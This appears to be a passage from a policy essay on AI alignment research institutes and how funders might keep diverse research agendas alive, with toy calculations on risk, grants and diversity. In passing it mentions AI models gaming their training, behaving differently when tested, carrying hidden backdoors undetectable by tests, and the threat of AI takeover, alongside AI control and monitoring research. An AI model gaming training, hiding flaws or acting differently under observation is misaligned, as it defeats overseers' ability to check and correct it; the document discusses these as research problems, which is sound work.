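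MIRI's own technical programme did not last. The institute began keeping most new work private in 2018, reported in 2020 that its newest lines of research had largely failed, and made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states the view behind this change: the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took that warning to the public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that the book was an instant bestseller and that a member of Congress held it up in the chamber.

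Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and two others have joined Resolution to continue the research on agents there, according to Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. One of the best-known results of this research is logical induction, a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices, which are good if no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

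Gillen thinks this work is "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligence comes soon, and that efforts to delay it are more important. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, he said that current human institutions probably could not align a superintelligence (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

MIRI brought in different people with different problems, and other researchers adopted its questions so widely that insiders now call a takeover by misaligned AI the traditional view. MIRI widened the range of ideas at first, but it also helped supply the assumptions that critics now call a monoculture.

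### ARC: two very different exports

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, after four years leading alignment research at OpenAI. There he helped develop training on human feedback, which is still the main alignment technique in use. That technique came from inside the labs, so new approaches evidently don't always need an independent institute.

ARC started small. Open Philanthropy had given it a little over $260,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, and LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center* lists three researchers and one person running operations. In the blog post *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor who spent two weeks there writes that ARC has a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

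ARC rejects a method if its researchers can tell any plausible story about how the method would eventually fail. This lets them discard many ideas without building anything. ARC admits that the approach may miss methods that exploit the structure of real models.

ARC's most widely adopted work came from its evaluations team rather than its theory. The team tested whether language models could carry out realistic tasks on their own, and it later became a separate organisation called METR. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving used METR's scale, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, as common ground. He also recalled that other governments paid more attention to findings from METR and similar groups when the UK AI Security Institute presented them alongside its own. Even a successful independent group may need an official partner before anyone acts on its results.

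The theoretical agenda is still a gamble. Developers now learn how a model behaves mostly by running it many times. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p*, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in *n* independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a model fails once in ten million answers, a test of a million answers has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities more efficiently than sampling can, by working out how the model produces its answers. An explanation of why a model gives truthful answers in training might also let researchers predict when it would stop, for instance if it is truthful only when its input looks like training.

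*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) explains why Christiano came back as executive director after working in government. The plan depends on two propositions. The first is that every computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives this less than even odds. In 2025, David Matolcsi published a series of posts on the obstacles, including one on finding explanations and another on estimating low probabilities.

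Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He estimates that the next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He argues that if every project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total reduction would be large. This argument works only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason.

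Christiano worries that much current work would fail together. He says the large majority of alignment research tries to shape how training generalises, prevent malicious behaviour, or detect misalignment. Approaches to shaping generalisation could fail together if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. Prevention methods could fail together once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detection would still warn people of misalignment, but they might have no good response. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

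A commenter objected that most of what the labs call alignment fits none of these categories, because it consists of building training environments and rewarding good behaviour in them. If so, effort is even more concentrated than Christiano suggests.

ARC's independence has also become less clear. Christiano has joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The appointment gives an outside theorist a way to influence a frontier lab, but it also gives the head of an independent institute duties towards a company whose models the institute hopes to make safe. He recuses himself from OpenAI matters in his part-time government job, but no similar recusal applies to ARC's research.

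### Timaeus and LawZero: theories that need a taker

Timaeus brought singular learning theory into alignment research, where almost nobody knew it. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed the theory to explain how models learn when, as in neural networks, many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics, and several younger researchers applied it to alignment to find out when during training a model acquires new behaviour.

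A simplified version of Watanabe's central formula scores each type of solution a network could learn from *n* examples:

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

*L* is the solution's average error and $\lambda$ measures its effective complexity. An ideal learner favours the solution with the lowest *F*. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, while another has an error of 0.49 and a complexity of 30. The simpler solution has the lower *F* up to about 20,000 examples, after which the more accurate one does. A model could therefore switch from one solution to another as training continues, even though nothing in the training data has changed.

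This might help developers find the moments when intervention would matter most. Real training only approximates the ideal learner, though, and a theory of when behaviour changes doesn't determine what the behaviour should be. Resolution says that Timaeus's agenda is one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with applications to billion-parameter models. The largest models are far bigger, and no lab is known to have changed its training because of this work. The agenda's clearest success is persuading other alignment researchers, since it became one of the foundations of Resolution.

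Unlike Timaeus, LawZero was well known from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also supports Bengio's safety research.

LawZero's proposal, Scientist AI, could check the plans of an ordinary AI agent. The system would weigh many theories *T* by how well they explain the data *D*, then average their predictions about whether action *a* would cause harm:

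$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_T P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

Suppose the leading theory has a 90% probability of being correct and predicts no harm from an action. A second theory has a 9% probability and predicts a 10% chance of harm, and a third has a 1% probability and predicts a 90% chance. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 1.8%. A system that blocks any action with an average risk above 1% would block this one, while a system that used only the leading theory would estimate no risk.

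It is hard to compute anything like this average for the real world, and to define harm well enough to predict it. Scientist AI also conflicts with commercial incentives, because companies earn money from agents that act. Resolution lists Scientist AI among the ideas it wants to explore, so other researchers take it seriously, but the leading labs continue to build agents.

### Redwood: from outsider to part of the plan

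Redwood Research comes closest to completing the chain. It started in Berkeley in 2021, funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. It first worked on making models more reliable and on understanding their internals, which others were also studying. In December 2023, with fewer than 30 people, it published its first major paper on AI control.

By 2025 the three largest labs were all working on control. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the labs' strategy now combines training a model's character, using models to supervise each other, and monitoring models closely, partly with tools from control research.

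Control was easier for developers to adopt than a new theory of learning because they could apply it to their existing models, test it by experiment and add it to their other precautions. They also needed better ways to oversee AI agents as they gave the agents more work. That need would probably have led the labs to something similar eventually, so Redwood's contribution may have been to define the problem and start the research a year or two sooner. That is a considerable gain if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

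It is less clear that Redwood's success will leave the field more diverse. A new agenda can make a field more diverse as it grows, but less diverse if it comes to dominate. Suppose 100 researchers are split 50, 30 and 20 between three agendas, so the effective number of agendas is 2.6. A new institute adds five people and a fourth agenda, which raises the number to 2.9. If others join until 40 of the 105 work on the new agenda, with the rest split as before, the number rises to 3.4. If 80 work on it, the number falls to 1.7.

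Christiano already counts control among the kinds of work that make up most of alignment research, and he thinks the field's methods would tend to fail together, though control alone is nowhere near 80% of the field. Redwood gave the labs an additional line of defence, but no reason to expect it to hold when models are much more capable than their overseers.

### Resolution: many bets in one organisation

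Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, was founded on the belief that most safety research at the labs "has collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them purely empirical. Its founders could have joined a lab and pursued a different approach there, but they expected urgent problems with current models to pull them away from it. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles.

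Irving himself complicates the complaint, because he told 80,000 Hours that the labs have chosen quite different approaches to safeguards and to training a model's character. Anthropic mostly explains values to its model and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules. Both approaches still depend on good behaviour carrying over from situations people can check to ones they cannot.

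Irving has distrusted that assumption for years. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about it at OpenAI around 2018. Later, at DeepMind, Irving worked on a model that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving partly accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on that when training moves beyond what people can supervise.

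Resolution therefore looks for principled reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone trains a superintelligence. It works mainly on learning theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), complexity theory, the personalities that models acquire, agent foundations and philosophy. The founders admit that none of these is highly likely to succeed alone. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. A 50% chance that something defeats all six, such as labs ignoring theoretical results, would lower that to 23%.

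Putting these lines of research in one organisation is supposed to make each more likely to work. For example, learning theory might show when training is most open to influence, while oversight research shows what to aim for then. Resolution argues that separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would have very few chances to combine those ideas before superintelligence arrives. But so much contact could make the groups alike, as in the simulations of divided organisations.

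Resolution plans a federated structure in which a handful of research directors will report to Irving but have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas. The final mix of agendas will depend on which directors join. This structure protects dissenters more than an ordinary hierarchy would, but less than separate employers would, because one person oversees every director and they all share a budget. The agent foundations team is an early sign that disagreement is possible. Gillen announced the team's arrival but said that joining did not mean endorsing all the other work there, and wrote of an earlier fear that automated alignment research might help make AI more capable.

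The scale is new for this kind of research. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, in Berkeley, London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving includes a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient is its only initial funder, and the founders hope to attract others once they can show results.

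Most of Resolution's first people and agendas, however, were already in the field. The founding team came from Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, and the agent researchers continue a tradition from MIRI. So far, Resolution has brought existing minority approaches together under one chief scientist and one funder. Their researchers have gained money, colleagues and computing power, but a single decision by Coefficient could now affect all of them.

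Resolution's founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced researchers who could help found organisations, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. It does not plan to train people who still need substantial mentoring, so it may also reduce their opportunities. A third of the grant depends partly on successful hiring, which gives Resolution a reason to recruit quickly. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving, which funds Resolution, is calling for founders to start more organisations, so it is funding groups that compete for the same people.

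Resolution hopes to reduce these effects by publishing openly, sharing its tools where security allows, and encouraging funders to support smaller groups. The grant also includes a small budget for shared infrastructure and for research at other organisations. That could help some rival groups keep operating, though it would make them partly dependent on Resolution's judgement.

Resolution's plan depends on AI systems doing much of the research. Theory may suit these systems better than experiments because a computer can check a proof, whereas an experiment can look successful for the wrong reason. But Resolution says a proof about a simplified model would never justify full confidence, and that mistakes in research judgement may be very hard to catch. ARC and RESI also plan to rely heavily on AI. If all three use the same few models, they may get similar suggestions and will depend on the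 labs for access to the best ones. Resolution expects to need strong security before a lab would share a model that is not widely available.

Labs would still have to adopt even a good result. Irving hopes to show, in theory or in small experiments, that one training method fails where another works, and then let a lab try the better one at scale. The safer method might be two to ten times slower. He told 80,000 Hours that companies in an all-out race would find it hard to switch, but that even slight pressure from governments could be enough to get them to do it.

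Resolution's first reported result is in pure mathematics. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), it has encoded work by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Hironaka is best known for a theorem on simplifying complicated geometric shapes, and singular learning theory uses that theorem to calculate a model's complexity. Resolution presents the project as a basis for later alignment research. The result suggests that the automation works on hard mathematics, but it doesn't yet make any AI system safer.

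### RESI: starting from cryptography

RESI, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed in August 2026. Its founders are Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start the institute, and the cryptographers Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser won a Turing Award and helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why.

Their model is the history of encryption. For centuries people invented codes, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. In the 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali helped to replace this cycle with a definition. Roughly, a code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which of two messages it conceals:

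$$\Big|\Pr[A(E(m_0))=1]-\Pr[A(E(m_1))=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $E(m)$ is the encrypted message, *A* is any test the attacker might run on it, and $\varepsilon$ is extremely small. The definition covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. A designer can prove that breaking the code would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard.

RESI wants similar definitions for AI safety, together with proofs of what is impossible. In 2022, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had already proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a flaw that no efficient test of its behaviour would reveal. Such proofs can help researchers avoid looking for solutions that don't exist.

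The institute also plans to study whether guarantees survive when people combine systems. In cryptography, for example, a random key as long as the message hides the message perfectly if the sender uses the key only once, but reusing the key for a second message lets an eavesdropper work out how the two messages differ. Similarly, an AI model that is safe alone might be unsafe in combination with other models, tools and institutions.

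The analogy with cryptography is limited because people disagree about what a superintelligence must not do, whereas cryptographers can say exactly what an attacker must not learn. A guarantee about AI may also need assumptions about training that nobody knows how to check, while a code can rest on a few well-studied mathematical assumptions. RESI replies that definitions and methods develop together, and that partial results could improve current systems.

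RESI brings more new people into alignment than Resolution has so far, and it plans to add economists and lawyers. But it is more connected to existing networks than its founders' backgrounds suggest. Irving's former team at the UK AI Security Institute ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences lists both Goldwasser and Bengio on that project's advisory board, along with Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. So the heads of three new institutes had all worked on the same government programme. This may help them learn from each other, but it also makes their judgements less independent.

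RESI's legal position is also provisional. According to its donation page, RESI is hosted at the Edward Charles Foundation, an arrangement that lets a new project accept gifts before it has a full legal structure of its own. Its website lists aims and possible subjects, from ways to verify an AI system's work to legal mechanisms, but at launch RESI had not chosen the leaders of its working groups. It has no known research results so far.

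### How soon could anyone tell?

Resolution and RESI are only months old, so neither has had time to show whether it can produce research that its founders would not have done elsewhere. Even the Howard Hughes investigators needed four or five years. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, so Resolution might reach its planned size at about the same time. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

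Even if one of these institutes changes what a lab does, it will be hard to tell how much the institute mattered. Murfet might have made the same discovery at Timaeus, and Goldwasser at a university. A fair assessment would also count the research that stopped when people moved.

ARC may provide the earliest test, because Christiano has said in advance what failure would look like. He thinks that if ARC's approach to explaining models is wrong, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He has not said which agenda it would take up next.

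## Which design choices would keep more agendas alive?

Funders are committing money now and cannot wait to see how Resolution and RESI turn out. None of the studies described so far compares the main ways to organise an institute, so funders have to rely on simple models, histories and a few results from other sciences. They also have cheaper options than founding an institute.

### One large institute or several small ones?

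An agenda can end because its ideas failed or because the institute hosting it closed. Suppose six agendas share one institute that has a 20% chance of closing within five years, which would end all six. Now suppose each agenda has its own institute, and these smaller institutes are twice as likely to close. On average, 3.6 agendas would survive instead of 4.8, but the chance of losing all six would fall from 20% to 0.4%.

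Small institutes therefore make sense if the main goal is to avoid losing every alternative at once. But the calculation also assumes that they close for unrelated reasons, which is unlikely if one funder pays for all six. A large institute is better for agendas that need each other's results, which is why Resolution houses several under one chief scientist.

Good Science Project's *Innovations in Scientific Institutions* (2025) gives another reason for separate employers, which is that scientists disagree more freely when their salaries come from different places. It supports this mostly with analogies to orchestras and basketball teams. It welcomes Tech Labs, a US National Science Foundation plan to give independent research teams $10 million to $50 million a year each. Even a rich funder can afford only a few teams at that price.

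Small groups can share some of their costs. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, so a group can have a place to work without setting up an organisation. But Foresight gives priority to projects built around AI, and groups that share offices and use similar tools may become more alike.

A large institute can also make small ones more expensive to run. In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders say they pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. Smaller groups may have to match those salaries or lose people.

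### Two, five or ten years?

Suppose a funder has $20 million to start agendas that each cost $1 million a year, and each agenda has an 80% chance of renewal whenever its grant ends.

| Length of each grant | Agendas started | Average number still funded in the tenth year | Average total cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 10 | 4.1 | $67 million |
| Five years | 4 | 3.2 | $36 million |
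| Ten years | 2 | 2 | $20 million |

Two-year grants start the most agendas and keep the most alive, but only if the funder can find another $47 million for renewals. Much of that money goes to agendas that end along the way, which is worthwhile if the reviews remove bad ideas but not if they remove slow ones. A two-year review would have missed the Howard Hughes investigators' later success.

Two years of funding can be enough for some research. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, received a two-year grant that pays five researchers to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. The team plans to release benchmarks, datasets and ways to reduce the problem, which it can produce in two years. A new mathematical theory of learning probably needs at least five. Ten-year grants protect that kind of work best but leave the funder little money for other projects.

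### Who should choose?

Having several funders keeps more agendas alive only if they judge proposals separately. Judging proposals takes staff, which is one reason large funders make large grants. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025 worth about $400 million in total, an average of $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund typically makes about 100 grants worth $30 million to $40 million in total, or $300,000 to $400,000 each on average. It has about seven staff and leaves the recommendations to part-time recommenders.

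Regranting lets more people decide which projects get funded, without needing new donors. In exchange, the original funder gives up some control and more bad projects get funded. Regranting also works less well if the regranters all come from the same circle or see each other's choices before making their own.

Getting a second grant is a more serious problem. A regranter with $500,000 can start a project but cannot support a team for five years. If the same large funder decides which projects continue, the extra variety may last only as long as the first grants. A funder could avoid this by reserving money for second grants and letting someone else decide who gets them.

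Reviewers from rival agendas can point out an assumption that everyone inside an institute accepts. The Perimeter Institute had such an adviser in Joseph Polchinski, though his presence doesn't show how much difference he made. But rivals also have a reason to give each other low scores, and averaging the scores makes this worse. If three reviewers give one proposal 9, 3 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 6, the second has the higher average even though the first impressed one reviewer far more. A funder that wants variety could publish the rivals' criticisms and let one enthusiastic reviewer approve some grants.

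### When should an institute stop?

In the earlier example of four research groups, a promise to wait for 100 trials kept a good method alive almost as well as separation did. An institute can make a similar promise by writing down, before it starts, which results would make it drop its agenda and how long it will wait for them. This makes it harder for an impatient funder to withdraw early or for a stubborn founder to keep going indefinitely.

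A stopping rule as vague as "We will stop if the approach looks unpromising" doesn't commit anyone to stopping, but a precise rule can end an agenda over a result that turns out not to matter. The institute could require an outside reviewer to approve any change to the rule, though this would reduce its freedom.

Funders can set expectations for a whole group of grants in the same way. Good Science Project suggests that they decide in advance what rate of honest failure they want, whether 10%, 50% or 90%. If a funder chooses ten projects that each have an even chance of working, all ten will succeed about one time in a thousand. Ten reports of success would suggest that the projects were easier than the funder intended, or that the reports overstated the results.

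### A cheaper option: the Alignment Project

An open call can reach people no grantmaker knows. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before. The $12 million covers a much narrower category than the $168 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety, security and training.

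More partners later brought the total to over £27 million. The call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The programme cost about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the programme's money and enough for 12 average projects. The company says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it had no influence on the selection and that the money let UK AISI support more of the proposals it had already vetted. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the programme. Even if the sponsors have no say in selection, having so many of them might discourage applicants who want to criticise what those companies do.

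In its call, UK AISI tried to widen the field by concentrating on areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated, and by arranging its questions by discipline so that specialists could go straight to a familiar subject. It admitted that many of the alignment questions concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight because its own team had worked on those, but it also welcomed proposals on other subjects.

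Five of the funded projects give some idea of the result:

- **Economics of rules and information:** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time. They also want to know whether designers could shape that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers.
- **Trust between people and AI:** TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces another economics project, by Smolin and Piotr Dworczak.
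- **Predictable training:** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution.
- **Scientist AI:** LawZero is developing a system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- **Awareness of tests:** this is the ELLIS Institute's project.

These projects differ in their assumptions as well as their subjects. The work on memory assumes that designers can predict how an AI system will respond to the information it has, while the work on training assumes that they can influence which solution a network reaches. Either could succeed even if the other failed. The economists also use methods that few alignment researchers know.

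The other two projects add less variety. LawZero had already raised about $30 million, so Scientist AI's survival probably didn't depend on a grant of at most £1 million. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, although expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The ELLIS Institute's project is on evaluation, which is already one of the largest areas of the field. Five projects cannot represent all 60, especially since UK AISI chose three of them to illustrate its range.

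The selection narrowed the pool at least geographically. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to a government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Even if 90% of applications had come from those eight countries, a lottery would have funded about six projects from elsewhere on average. Reviewers may have had good reasons for their choices, and people in different countries often have the same ideas. But UK AISI judged proposals on feasibility and team capability as well as innovation, and the first two criteria tend to favour applicants with familiar plans and strong records.

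The advisory board is fairly varied. Besides Bengio and Goldwasser, it includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and the cognitive scientist Marcelo Mattar, according to UK AISI. UK AISI's staff also helped shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets. This probably helped outsiders explain why their work mattered, though it may also have moved their proposals closer to the staff's views.

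Funding calls also need to be repeated to keep new agendas alive. UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Without a successor programme, economists who spent two years learning about alignment may return to their old subjects when their grants end. The call has started new work for much less than a large institute costs, but there is not yet evidence that it can sustain that work.

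### Lotteries, prizes and university posts

UK AISI could have added a lottery while keeping expert review, for example by funding the best 40 of the 101 shortlisted proposals and drawing the other 20 at random from the remaining 61. Avin's model gives some reason to expect that this would increase exploration, particularly if the lottery gave unfamiliar proposals a better chance. Because the 20 winners and 41 losers would differ only by luck, a funder could also make a fair comparison of how many in each group were still working on their idea later. The drawback is that some weaker proposals would be funded over stronger ones.

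Other open calls have different drawbacks. The Challenge Fund, another UK AISI programme, offers grants of up to £200,000, but it normally pays them monthly in arrears and requires milestone reports, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit may have no savings to cover its expenses in the meantime. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own tool, Tinker, for safety research on models with downloadable weights. These credits are cheap and useful, but they can fund only work that needs Tinker.

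Prizes cost the funder nothing until someone succeeds. They suit people who already have a salary and questions with a recognisable answer, such as whether a particular theorem is true. They are much less suitable for an agenda whose first task is to decide what success would mean.

A university post gives one person more security than most institutes can. A $5 million endowment with a 4% spending rate pays for a post that costs $200,000 a year, so Resolution's grant could have endowed 32. The histories of neural networks and of law and economics show that people in such posts can keep a minority approach alive. But departments have to agree to hire them, and professors spread across 32 departments would have fewer chances to work together. Posts also take time to fill, which matters if very capable AI may arrive soon.

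An institute is worth its extra cost when the work needs a full-time team, expensive computing or people no university would hire. If a tenured economist needs only two years of research funding, a grant is a better use of the money.

### When every institute asks the same AI

Separate employers and funders may do little to keep agendas distinct if everyone asks the same AI system what to try next. If six of ten equal-sized institutes with different agendas switch to the same suggested agenda, the effective number of agendas falls from ten to 2.5, even though every institute still has its own money, director and staff.

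If two institutes use the same AI model to review each other's results, both may miss the same flaw. Software such as Lean can check a proof no matter which model wrote it, but it cannot check whether the theorem describes a real AI system.

Fazelpour and colleagues simulated how shared advice might affect a whole field. In each run, 100 teams make 20 yes-or-no decisions about their research. AI tools can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to design a study with patients. On its own, each team has the expertise to explore only five, ten or fifteen of the decisions.

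In every round, a team has a 10% or 20% chance of learning from its neighbours. Otherwise it explores alone or asks the AI, and both use up the round even if they yield nothing. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared it with the same community without AI.

The results depend on how far the two halves of the problem can be solved separately. The measure is the share of influences on a decision that come from its own half:

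$$\rho = \frac{\sum k_{\text{in}}}{\sum k_{\text{in}}+\sum k_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $k_{\text{in}}$ counts the influences on a decision's value from its own half, including the decision itself, and $k_{\text{out}}$ counts those from the other half. If each decision has ten influences and seven are from its own half, ρ is 0.7. The researchers compared three kinds of advice.

| What the AI recommends | When the halves are separate | When the halves are entangled | Effect on diversity |
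|---|---|---|---|
| The leading team's choices | Helps, mostly with light or moderate use | Little or no help, and harmful with heavy use | Falls by 25% on average |
| The choices of a random team from the top tenth | Helps even with heavy use | Little or no help, and harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| The best single change for the team that asks | Helps | Helps | Steady or slightly higher with light use |

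Identical advice nearly always produced early gains, but it also drew teams to the same strategy before they had found better ones and wasted rounds on suggestions that didn't fit a team's other choices. Teams that could explore only five decisions alone kept a small benefit to the end. When teams could explore fifteen, the early gains often turned into losses, because these teams had more to lose by giving up their own exploration.

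Alignment institutes probably resemble the more capable teams, and their problems often depend on one another. For example, the value of a proof about an AI system depends on whether someone has chosen the right definition of safety. An institute might therefore progress faster in its first year with AI but still end up worse off, along with everyone else who followed the same advice.

The simulation may understate the danger. Its teams know at once whether a suggestion is an improvement, so bad advice only wastes their time, whereas an alignment researcher may not discover for years that a plausible idea was wrong. On the other hand, the simulation's most successful kind of advice came from an AI that knew everything about a team's choices and could perfectly predict the effect of each change, which no real system can do.

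Some precautions take little effort. Researchers can write down their own ideas before they consult a model, and institutes can use models from different companies for suggestions and for checking. Institutes can also limit how often staff ask for research directions, which Fazelpour and colleagues call a query budget. In the simulation, personalised AI helped more when people focused their own exploration on decisions it could not advise on. The main drawback of using several models is that some will be weaker than the best one available.

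### Is there time to explore?

If very capable AI is only a few years away, a new theory that takes ten years to develop will arrive too late. Developers will have to use methods that already work on their models, so improving those methods seems the best use of scarce researchers and computing power. These methods also produce quick feedback. OpenAI says that releasing more capable systems gradually, with stronger safeguards each time, reveals problems early and gives concrete evidence about what works. Without that feedback, researchers can spend years going in the wrong direction.

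OpenAI says that outside work is especially important if today's main methods stop working as AI improves, and that this work should be "uncorrelated" with its own. A short deadline makes a shared mistake more serious, because there may be no time to notice it, train people in another approach and start again.

Both arguments can be right, since a short deadline has two opposite effects. Suppose current methods have a chance *s* of working on much more capable systems. Moving some effort to an alternative lowers the chance of success by *c* in the cases where current methods would have worked. If they fail, the field has a chance *r* of recovering without the alternative, and the alternative has a chance *a* of being ready and working. The net gain from exploring is

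$$G=(1-s)(1-r)\,a-s\,c$$

Let *s* be 70%, *c* four percentage points and *a* 15%. If the field has plenty of time and a 50% chance of recovering from a failure, exploring lowers the chance of success by about half a percentage point. If there is no time to recover, exploring raises the chance by 1.7 points. But a short deadline also makes the alternative less likely to be ready, and if *a* falls to 5% as a result, exploring lowers the chance by 1.3 points.

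Although these numbers are only illustrative, they show why someone who thinks no alternative can produce anything useful in time should reject exploration, however much current methods have in common. The reply works best for alternatives that could deliver within a few years, including new ways to test the methods developers already use. A good example is the ELLIS Institute's project, which studies current models but tests an assumption behind much of the field's evidence, that models behave the same way in tests as in use.

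The value of exploring also depends on who leaves other work to do it. An economist at Yale was probably not going to improve OpenAI's training methods, so *c* is small. If *c* is one percentage point instead of four, exploring raises the chance of success by 0.8 points even when *a* is only 5%. An institute needs a much better alternative to justify hiring from the labs' safety teams than to justify recruiting outsiders.

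Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams spread their work across different possible dates. The head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks most of this work is worth doing even if progress is slower.

### What to record and check after two years

Two years is too short a time to judge whether an institute has changed its field, but long enough to see whether it has become like other institutes. The evidence is much easier to collect if the founders record what the institute was like at the start.

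| At founding, record | After two years, check |
|---|---|
| The assumptions the agenda needs, marking those that the field's largest agendas share | Whether most staff still work on something that could succeed if the largest agendas failed |
| Each recruit's previous subject and the job they would otherwise have taken | How many came from outside alignment, and whether any small agenda lost its people |
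| Each funder's share, the date its money ends and the source of its wealth | The effective number of funders, counting a shared donor once |
| How many people elsewhere work on the agenda | Whether outsiders have taken it up, leaving out former staff |
| The results that would end the agenda, and the deadline for them | Whether any have arrived, and whether the institute followed its rule |
| Which AI models the staff use, and the ideas they had before consulting them | How many new projects began as an AI suggestion, and how many other institutes are pursuing the same ones |

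Founders tend to see their own work as unusual, so people from rival agendas should judge the first row. They could read short descriptions of several institutes' projects, with the names removed, and group the ones that would fail for the same reason. If they group the new institute's projects with a frontier lab's, the institute has probably added staff to an existing agenda.

A funder should also keep a list of the best proposals it rejected and check on those groups when it checks on the ones it funded. If eight of ten funded groups and seven of ten similar unfunded groups are still working on their original ideas after two years, most of the funded ideas would have survived without the grants. The next grants should then go to people who cannot continue without funding.
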